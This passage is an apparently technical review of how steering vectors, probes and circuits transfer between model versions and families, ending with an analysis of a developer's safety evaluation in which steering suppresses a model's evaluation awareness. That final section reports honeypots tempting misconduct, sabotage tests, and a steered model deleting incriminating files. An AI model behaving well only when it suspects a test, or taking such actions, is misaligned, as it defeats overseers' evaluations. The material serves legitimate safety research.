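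These findings conflict less with those of Prakash and colleagues than they seem to, because the same heads can remain useful while the connections between them change. Prakash and colleagues tested an old list of heads, while Wang and colleagues compared new lists of edges. The high faithfulness that Wang and colleagues report before fine-tuning doesn't mean that the base model already had the mechanism for arithmetic, since a circuit can faithfully reproduce a model that gets most answers wrong.

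Rewiring matters more for an ablation of a single connection. For instance, Shih and colleagues trained two models from the same Qwen weights, and blocking the same attention connection removed most of an edit's selectivity in only one of them.

### Reasoning vectors moved between versions

Steering vectors provide a more direct test of reuse. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the experimenters kept a model's weights fixed and trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. They then inserted the whole set into other versions of the model. The versions were the base model, the "Instruct" model that follows instructions and, for Qwen, a "Math" model. The table gives the transfer ratios, with the model that supplied the vectors before the arrow:

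| Transfer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The median of the 14 ratios is 0.34. In all three families, vectors carried over better from Base to Instruct than from Instruct to Base. One possible reason is that a base model has more to learn from the training, such as how to set out a solution step by step. An Instruct model may already do this, so its vectors would lack this skill.

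A small disturbance could make the ratio negative even if the vectors don't point the wrong way. If the Instruct model's own vectors add only 6 points, a loss of 2 points from the carried vectors gives a ratio of −0.33.

The positive ratios are also hard to interpret, because the vectors can raise accuracy just by making the model's output less random. In the main evaluation, the experimenters sampled each token according to its probability. With sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks without vectors and 42.9% with its own. Always choosing the most probable token raised the score without vectors to 24.8%, an increase equal to 37% of the vectors' gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same change raised the score from 11.7% to 21.5%, compared with 25.8% for sampling with vectors, so it achieved 70% of the gain. If the transfer tests also used sampling, transferred vectors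 that only reduced randomness could reach ratios close to many of those in the table. Repeating the transfers without sampling would show whether the vectors do more than reduce randomness.

A vector trained only for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt achieved about 75% of that vector's gain. A text prefix doesn't require two models to share internal coordinates, so it would be a useful control whenever reasoning vectors are transferred between them.

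*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also transferred vectors from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without rebuilding them, to two other reasoning models with the same architecture. It compared each steered model with its own unsteered baseline. This comparison can show whether the transferred vector helps, but calculating a transfer ratio would also require building a vector in each recipient model.

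### Instruction vectors in base models

A vector transferred from one model to another can work better than the target model's own vector. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of worked examples. To choose the attention heads, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text and looked for heads whose average output under the real instruction restored the right answer.

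These vectors worked much better in models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues then added each post-trained model's vectors to its base version. In three base models, accuracy rose almost as high as it had with the same vectors in the post-trained model. In the Llama-3.2 models, the effects were minimal or slightly negative.

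Where the transfer worked, the post-trained model's vectors generally steered the base model better than vectors from the base model's own activations, giving a transfer ratio above 1. This is mainly because the base model is poor at extracting a task from an instruction, so its own vectors are weak.

The attention heads that produced the vectors differed between versions. In the base models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were several layers deeper on average than those that mattered only for worked examples. After post-training, the two groups were at almost the same average depth. The base model could therefore use a vector that somewhat different heads had produced in the post-trained model. Reusing a vector requires later layers to respond to it in the same way, but earlier layers don't have to produce it by the same mechanism.

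### Quantised copies

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits to save memory. It usually rounds each number, so the quantised model keeps the original's coordinates, but every function in the network changes slightly. Some methods first rotate the activations with a fixed matrix $R$ to reduce extreme values. If the residual stream stays rotated, an experimenter who added a vector $v$ in the original model has to add $Rv$ instead.

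*One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering against toxic text transfers almost completely to quantized copies of Gemma and Granite models. The experimenters fitted steering maps, which can push different activations in different directions, to the full-precision model. They then applied these maps to 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (NF4) copies and compared them with maps refitted on each copy. At the strength they tested, both the original and refitted maps removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity, so the transfer ratio must lie between $88/92 = 0.96$ and $92/88 = 1.05$.

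This test is not very sensitive because so little toxicity is left. A map that leaves 12% of the toxicity leaves 50% more than one that leaves 8%, yet the ratio of their effects (88% and 92% removed) is 0.96. A weaker push would make differences easier to see. There is more direct evidence for the 8-bit copies, where refitting changed the average push by only 2% to 3%, no more than refitting at full precision did.

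The steering strength may still need adjusting. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) therefore compares models at strengths that produce the same change in behaviour, instead of at the same nominal strength. At these matched strengths, steering sentiment in three models did little harm to their other capabilities.

Rounding the activations can leave a larger gap. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) strengthened the 30 heads that attended most to the answer in a retrieval task, both in a full-precision model and in a copy with 4-bit activations. In three of the four settings, the full-precision model reached about 61% accuracy and the copy reached 52% to 54%. In the fourth, both fell to about 2%. These accuracies were measured after steering, so they combine its effect with the damage quantisation had already done.

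### Inherited and independent similarity

None of the fine-tuning or quantisation results shows that unrelated models would respond in the same way. A fine-tuned copy starts out identical to its parent, so every intervention initially has the same effect on both. The experiments measure how much of this agreement remains after the weights change, not whether training from a different starting point would have produced the same heads or directions.

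The different sizes of Pythia avoid this problem because they share no weights, but they share an architecture, training data and a training procedure, any of which could explain why they learn similar algorithms. Trott found similar timing in models with different random starting points, so similar timing doesn't require a common starting point either. Networks trained on the same problem can also learn different solutions, as the small networks trained on modular addition did.

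Comparing Pythia with GPT-2 provides some evidence from outside the family. The IOI circuits in both models contain heads that lower the probability of names already in the prompt. In the original study of GPT-2, these heads hurt performance by lowering the probability of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia, because they mostly lower the probability of the repeated, wrong name. Ablating the same type of head could therefore have opposite effects on performance in the two models.

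In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) compared four models from different developers: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task was to judge whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. They searched each model separately for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the edges, and the others contained 7% to 13%. In all four models, the first MLP was among the most important components, and later MLPs contributed most directly to the final preference.

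Despite this broad similarity, the circuits were not equally robust. On sentences from another dataset, GPT-2's circuit was right 95% of the time, Llama's 91%, Gemma's 70% and Qwen's only 33%, while the full models scored between 84% and 92%. The correct answer was always a person, so a circuit that always favoured people would also score well. Whether a circuit works on new prompts can depend on the model, even when the task and search method are the same. Punzo and colleagues could compare the four circuits, but they could not run one model's circuit in another, because there is no given correspondence between the models' edges. For steering vectors, researchers have tried to supply a correspondence by learning a map between the two models' activations.

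## Carrying a steering vector between models through a learned map

A steering vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only in the model it came from. Gemma-2 2B represents each token position with 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2 9B with 3,584, so a vector from one is the wrong length to add to the other's activations.

Even models of equal width may order their coordinates differently or flip their signs, as Sweeney showed. Murphy and Brostow (2026) generalize this to rotations in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before their components use it. In such a model, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so two training runs need not end up with the same orientation.

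To avoid both problems, researchers can run the two models on the same texts, learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, and use that map to translate the vector.

### Fitting a map on shared text

Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the residual streams of models A and B at a chosen layer of each, on the same text $x$. An affine map consists of a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$:

$$h_B(x) \approx M h_A(x) + b.$$

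A common way to find them is ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert M \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large entries in $M$. The matrix has millions of entries, and experimenters often fit it on only several thousand texts, so without the penalty $M$ would partly fit noise. Experimenters usually check the map with $R^2$, the share of the variation in $h_B$ that it predicts on new texts.

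The texts used to fit the map don't need labels, so if a map fitted on encyclopedia sentences successfully transfers a truthfulness vector, it can't have learned the direction from examples marked true or false.

Models from different developers split text into different tokens, so the token positions don't match one to one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares only the last token of each text, which lets it connect models from different families.

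### One rule for steering vectors and another for probes

Suppose an experimenter adds $\delta$ to A's residual stream. The corresponding change in B is

$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes forward through $M$.

A probe is not a change in the state. It is a set of weights $w$ that turns a state into a score, $w^\top h_A$. To use it in B, we have to write A's state in terms of B's, which takes a reverse map $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, fitted in the same way with the models exchanged. ($M$ has no inverse when the widths differ.) Substituting gives

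$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c.$$

The probe's weights in B are therefore $N^\top w$. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect their order.

For example, let $M = \text{diag}(2, 0.5)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is $N = \text{diag}(0.5, 2)$. The same vector $(1, 1)$ then becomes

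$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{as a steering vector:}\quad & M(1,1) = (2,\ 0.5) \\
\text{as a probe:}\quad & N^\top(1,1) = (0.5,\ 2)
\end{aligned}
$$

These two directions have a cosine of $2/4.25 = 0.47$, so they are about 62° apart. In A, the probe scores the states $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ both at 4. In B, these states are $(6, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1.5)$, and the weights $(0.5, 2)$ again score both at 4. Carrying the probe by the steering rule would instead give the weights $(2, 0.5)$, which score the states at 12.25 and 4.75.

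If the map is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so the two rules give the same vector. They differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole sparse autoencoders between models. They used the probe rule for the part that detects a feature and the steering rule for the part that writes it back into the activations.

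*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes the offset in the carried vector, which it defines as $Mv + b$. A large offset would change the vector's direction. If $Mv = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$, for example, the sum is 72° away from $Mv$. Every vector carried from A would also get the same offset, whatever behaviour it stood for. The paper's vectors still worked, so the offset may have been small compared with $Mv$.

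### Setting the strength in each model

The map supplies a direction, but the useful strength depends on how large the target's activations are. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the residual stream has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A vector of length 4 would be 40% as long as Llama's stream, 10% as long as Qwen's and 0.01% as long as Gemma's. They therefore rescale each carried vector to length 1 and make the push proportional to the stream:

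$$h \leftarrow h + a\lVert h \rVert w.$$

Even this doesn't make strengths comparable. A push with $a = 0.1$ disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text roughly 100 times as much as it did the other models' predictions. Sadeghi and Becker solve this by comparing vectors at a fixed side effect. They measure how far steering changes the predicted next-token probabilities on a set $\mathcal{N}$ of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences:

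$$K = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $K$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For small steering strengths, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so effects between tested strengths are interpolated linearly in $\sqrt{K}$. Suppose two strengths give $K = 0.0004$ and $K = 0.0036$, with steering effects of 0.2 and 0.6. A budget of $K = 0.0016$ is halfway between them in $\sqrt{K}$, so the interpolated effect is 0.4.

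This prevents a vector from looking better just because it disturbs the model more. But it equalises the disturbance only on neutral sentences, so two vectors with the same $K$ could still disrupt the task to different degrees.

### Transfers within model families in 2025

Most of the 2025 studies used different sizes of one model family, which share a tokeniser and probably much of their training data.

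In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between models without running any text through them. Each model has one output vector per token, which it compares with the residual stream to calculate that token's logit. For 20,000 tokens, they computed the cosine between every pair of vectors in each model, then correlated these cosines between models. The correlations were high among the GPT-2 models and among the Llama 3 models, but low among the Gemma 2 models.

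They then fitted $M$ to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to carry steering vectors from middle layers. For behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination, vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly shifted the 8B version's answers the same way its own vectors did. In the GPT-2 models, the carried vectors usually reduced toxic text about as much as the models' own vectors did, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it.

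Lee and colleagues suggest that a map between output vectors works in the middle of a network because layers add to the residual stream, so a push towards a token's output vector can survive to the end. The tokens closest to a steering vector support this. For the preference for immediate rewards, the vector carried from the 8B to the 3B model was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate", and the 3B model's own vector was close to "straightforward" and "simple".

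Lee and colleagues compared the transferred vector with the target's own vector and, in GPT-2, with no steering. They did not test a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on direction. They also did not try steering in Gemma 2, where the low similarity of the output vectors would have allowed a good test of their explanation.

Bello and colleagues fitted their map on activations from ten million tokens of general text and used it to carry steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. They compared the logit differences under the carried vector with those under the 9B model's own vector, using the same multiple-choice questions as Tan and colleagues. On most tasks, the two sets of logit differences were highly correlated and the mean squared error between them was low.

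The correlation is weak evidence, because questions differ even without steering. Suppose three questions have unsteered logit differences of −4, 0 and 4. The native vector raises each by 1, and the carried vector does nothing. The steered values are then −3, 1, 5 and −4, 0, 4, which have a correlation of 1. The mean squared error is also 1, which does show a difference, but a carried vector that does nothing would have a low error on any task that the native vector barely affects. Subtracting the unsteered values before computing the correlation would remove the differences between questions that exist without steering.

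Chen and colleagues trained maps in both directions at once, penalizing them when one failed to undo the other. They tested a map by running the early layers of one model, mapping the resulting activations into the other model, and running that model's later layers. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave an average prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but higher than the medium model's 2.77. Mapping from Gemma-2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 60%.

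A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on translated activations from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language instead of English and transferred them between the 2B and 9B models. The transferred vectors worked almost as well as vectors built in the receiving model for some languages and hardly worked for others.

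Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to carry steering vectors between models for several purposes, including removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models had up to 3 billion parameters and that the maps were trained on each task's own data. Bello and colleagues report that the maps were mainly non-linear autoencoders and that affine maps gave mixed or negative results. A map trained on a task's own data can show that an intervention transfers, but not that training the map on general text would have been enough.

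### Probes and steering vectors between three families

Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which carries over better. Sadeghi and Becker designed their study to compare the two, using all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

They first asked whether a model's best probe is also its best steering vector. The usual steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. A good probe also takes account of how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the group averages differ by $(1, 1)$, but the variance within each group is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best probe is proportional to $(1/9, 1)$, because the first coordinate is too noisy to be of much use. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two:

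$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference.

The two concepts were truthfulness, using answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. They scored probes by AUC-ROC, the ranking measure that Huang and colleagues used. For truthfulness steering, they measured how much the vector increased the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment steering, they measured how much it increased the likelihood of positive words relative to negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

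In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. On truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference barely separated true from false answers (AUC-ROC of 0.60), yet it steered well.

The maps that carry directions between models were fitted by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. The probe score below is the carried probe's AUC-ROC minus 0.5, divided by the same difference for the target model's own probe. The steering score is the transfer ratio for the mean-difference direction, measured at the fixed level of side effect.

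| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

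Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

Sadeghi and Becker don't present this as a firm result. Before the experiments, they decided to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and one below 0.5 weak sharing. By these criteria, in one case (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) only the probe carried over strongly, and in two cases (sentiment into Qwen) both the probe and the steering vector did. The other nine cases are inconclusive because their steering ratios fall between the thresholds. The 12 cases are also not independent, since each model takes part in four of the six pairs.

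The probe scores also somewhat overstate how well probes carry over. When the target's own probe is nearly perfect, a carried probe can lose a third of its separation between the groups and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUC-ROC. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation. By this measure, they still beat steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. A third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question, followed the same pattern as truthfulness. Probes kept 82% to 92% of their separation, and steering towards "I don't know" kept 30% to 79% of its effect.

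The choice of rule made a large difference. Using the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma lowered their scores to between −0.10 and 0.17. Steering vectors did worse with the probe rule than with the steering rule in all 12 cases, and those carried from Gemma by the probe rule had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

A carried vector can also work even if it doesn't resemble the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's native vector, although their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 and −0.02, low enough to expect failure. Sadeghi and Becker think most of the native vector's length lies in directions unrelated to sentiment, so the carried vectors could point away from those directions and still share the useful part.

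Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

### The texts used to fit the map

Armstrong and colleagues directly varied the texts used to fit the map. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried vectors between all 110 ordered pairs of models. One vector points from wrong answers towards right ones, and they used it to choose among the options in the question sets ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA. Another separates positive from negative film reviews.

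For the question sets, the table shows the carried vector's gain over the unaided model as a share of the gain from the target's own vector. For sentiment, it shows accuracy. Chance is 50%, and the target's own vectors averaged 89.5%.

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled task texts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
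| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random vector through the ordinary-question map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative value means the model chose worse answers with the carried vector than with no vector. With suitable texts, carried vectors worked nearly as well as native ones in models from other developers, but with maths problems alone they were close to useless.

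The ARC score in the top row is low even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. This may be because those texts contained only questions, while the vector is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

The ridge formula shows why coverage matters. Suppose the two models correspond perfectly, so that $h_B = T h_A$ once the averages are subtracted, and let $C = \sum_x h_A h_A^\top$. Ridge regression then finds

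$$M = T\,C\,(C + \beta I)^{-1}.$$

Along a direction where the squared activations sum to $e$, the map multiplies a vector by $e/(e+\beta)$ before applying $T$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the squared activations sum to 99 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second. The map then sends $(1, 1)$ to $T(0.99, 0)$, so the second coordinate is lost even though the models match exactly. Armstrong and colleagues use the share of the vector's length that survives, here $0.99/\sqrt{2} = 0.70$, as a coverage score. Computing it requires no labels from the target, and in over 16,000 runs the score tracked how well vectors carried over.

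Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only on Wikipedia, so poor coverage could explain some of the steering loss they measured. It doesn't by itself explain why steering lost more than probing, because both used maps fitted on the same texts. Repeating their comparison with unlabelled reviews and answers added to the Wikipedia sentences would help show whether poor coverage contributed to the loss.

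Armstrong and colleagues carried their vectors forward through $M$, although they used them to read activations. This is reasonable for a mean difference, because mapping it forward approximates the target model's own mean difference. It works only if that difference is a good probe, which it was not for Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's study.

These experiments need random controls. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The carried direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Comparisons with native vectors can also be uninformative if all the scores are close together. Pinto describes a 2026 experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models, in which carried vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, native vectors 68.0% and a baseline 65.7%. The difference between carried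 and native vectors was not statistically significant.

### Concept vectors carried by a rotation

Murphy and Brostow used a much more restrictive map. They fitted it on vectors for individual words instead of activations, and required it to be a rotation. For each word $t$, the vector is

$$v_t = J^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's output vector and $J$ describes how, on average, a small change at the chosen layer affects the final residual stream. This makes $v_t$ the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce the word. If the layers in between did nothing, $J$ would be the identity matrix and $v_t$ would be the output vector that Lee and colleagues used.

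The rotation $R$ minimises $\sum_t \lVert R v_t^A - v_t^B \rVert^2$ over the fitting words, after centring the vectors. Unlike a general matrix, it can't stretch any direction. When the models' widths differ, it rotates a subspace that fits in both, and reflections are allowed. Each $v_t$ describes a sensitivity, so a general change of coordinates would transform it by the probe rule, even though Murphy and Brostow use it for steering. A rotation transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way.

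They fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others with different stems, in 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. A push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They therefore recorded how steering changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated the changes from the carried vector with those from the target's own:

| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
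|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map (ridge) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The rotation's correlation was 92% of the linear map's. These are rank correlations, so the carried vectors did not necessarily have 92% of the native effect. The shuffled control shows that the match depends on fitting the rotation to correctly paired words.

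The same method carried vectors between language models and models that handle images. In one test, researchers gave Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures, an image of two dog photographs side by side. They took the difference between a text-only model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to the half of the image they wanted to change. Across 24 pairs of objects, the model named the new object in only that half in 92% of tests. The other rows cover SDXL, which generates images, and classifiers trained without any text to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

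| Transfer | Carried vector | Shuffled or other control | Target's own vector | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model → Qwen3-VL (new object named) | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Language model → SDXL (new object drawn) | 55% | at most 0.2% | 89% | 0.62 |
| Language model → image classifier (change in logit) | 3.10 | 0.06 | 13.5 | 0.23 |
| Image classifier → language model (change in logit) | 3.11 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.20 |

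The logit changes are relative to the other categories. Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, so their high ratios are less surprising than the positive results for the classifiers. In the classifiers, though, about two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related categories, so steering towards one breed of dog mostly raised the logits for dogs in general.

Strength also affected the comparison between maps. With whole images in Qwen3-VL, ridge scored 85% and the rotation 72% at the same strength. With the strength tuned for each map, the rotation scored 87% and ridge 84%.

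### Whether models converge on shared representations

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, arguing that neural networks trained on different data and tasks converge towards a shared representation of the world. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, a vector found in one model would be evidence about models in general.

The transfers across families support some version of this. Armstrong and colleagues' vectors came close to native performance when the map was learned from suitable texts, and random vectors did not. Murphy and Brostow's classifiers were not trained on text, yet all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed positive transfer in both directions.

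Some of the similarity between models may come from word statistics. Language models learn from overlapping text, and words that occur together in that text will lie close together in almost any model. Murphy and Brostow tested this with GloVe, a set of 300-number word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other. Rotating the GloVe vectors into Qwen3-VL changed the named object in 51% of tests, compared with 74% for Murphy and Brostow's own vectors reduced to 300 dimensions. Word statistics can therefore account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

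Murphy and Brostow also compared how different models arrange the same words, using a score (CKA) that is 1 for the same arrangement and about 0 for unrelated ones. In late layers, the word vectors of models from different families scored 0.78. Output vectors alone scored 0.64. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept the output vectors, the score was still 0.57. The score rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, although it would be expected to keep rising if models continued to converge.

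One piece of evidence for convergence looks no better than chance. Bello and colleagues compared 16,384 feature vectors from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B with the same number from one for Gemma-2 9B. They fitted a linear map from the 9B vectors to the 2B vectors and took the small remaining error, a total length of about 114, as support for a shared space. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is common, their total length is $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. A regression with 3,584 predictors would leave about

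$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - 3584/16384} \approx 113$$

even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices in their comparison gave much larger errors, perhaps because their entries were larger to begin with. The features of two autoencoders also come in arbitrary order, so there is no reason for the rows to match.

Models with similar representations may use them differently. Armstrong and colleagues cite Usama and Chang (2026), who found that information shared between models can be easy to decode from each model yet have little influence on its predictions. Probes also transfer better than steering vectors, which suggests the same thing, subject to Sadeghi and Becker's reservations. In Murphy and Brostow's experiments, the side effects of two models' own vectors for the same word correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45.

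The evidence therefore favours a limited form of convergence. Separately trained models often arrange concepts similarly enough for a linear map to carry a direction between them, at least for concepts covered by the texts used to fit the map. Researchers still have to measure how strongly the target model responds. Overlapping training data is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, because none of these studies compared language models trained on separate collections of text. The image classifiers come closest to such a test, and they had the lowest transfer ratios.

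## Developers' safety evaluations and published claims that rely on carry-over

The researchers in the previous sections mostly set out to measure carry-over. Developers rely on it when they steer a model during safety tests, because they want to know how the model will behave after release, when nobody is steering it.

### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. It is still common in recent models and not always visible in what they write, as Anthropic reported for its model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

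Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes in detail an attempt to measure the influence of evaluation awareness by steering. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) The main dataset consisted of 100 invented scenarios, or honeypots, that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence. The experimenters subtracted 14 vectors from the model's activations, one at a time:

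- Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these had become more active on safety tests during training, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". The experimenters found the other six by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four were differences between the activations on the last token of two prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

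They applied each vector at every token and tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without seriously degrading the output. They used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. As a control, they also subtracted ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones.

| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Steered: misaligned actions | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
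|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. The random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature ran on all 100 prompts, none of the 1,000 steered responses was misaligned, which is good evidence that the direction of the autoencoder features mattered. The control is weaker for the other four vectors because Anthropic multiplied them by a common factor without equalising their lengths, so some may have changed the activations more than the random features did.

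The figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, all measured at strengths chosen to make effects visible. A new set of prompts would probably give a lower maximum. Even without this selection, 8 cases in 100 would have a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. Raj's experiments avoided the selection problem by fixing the layer and strength before the final test.

The result for financial crimes could mean that the effect did not carry over to that dataset, or that the model had little awareness of being tested to begin with. The unsteered responses are more informative, since the model mentioned a test in only 10% of them and behaved well in the rest too.

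In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when steered with a vector that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation. The unsteered response did not mention a test, so the model may have refused partly because it suspected one without saying so. However, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

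### The assumption behind the conclusion

Anthropic concludes that the model's avoidance of misconduct depends partly on evaluation awareness. This is a reasonable conclusion about the honeypots. To learn anything about behaviour after release, one also has to assume that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{test}}\big[s(M_I(x))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{deployment}}\big[s(M(x))\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 for a misaligned action and 0 otherwise. The experiment measures the left side, the steered model on test prompts. The right side is the unsteered model in real use.

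The model's behaviour under steering can differ from its behaviour in real use even if steering has a real effect on the test prompts. Steering may stop the model from mentioning a test without removing its internal recognition of one. It may also damage something else that good behaviour needs. Real situations also differ from honeypots in much more than the cues that suggest a test. The 8–9% figure therefore does not estimate how often the released model would misbehave.

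Anthropic looked for supporting evidence in unsteered behaviour, using 1,000 responses from an earlier training snapshot. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the four features that had grown more active distinguished misaligned responses from good ones only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play a small part in normal behaviour.

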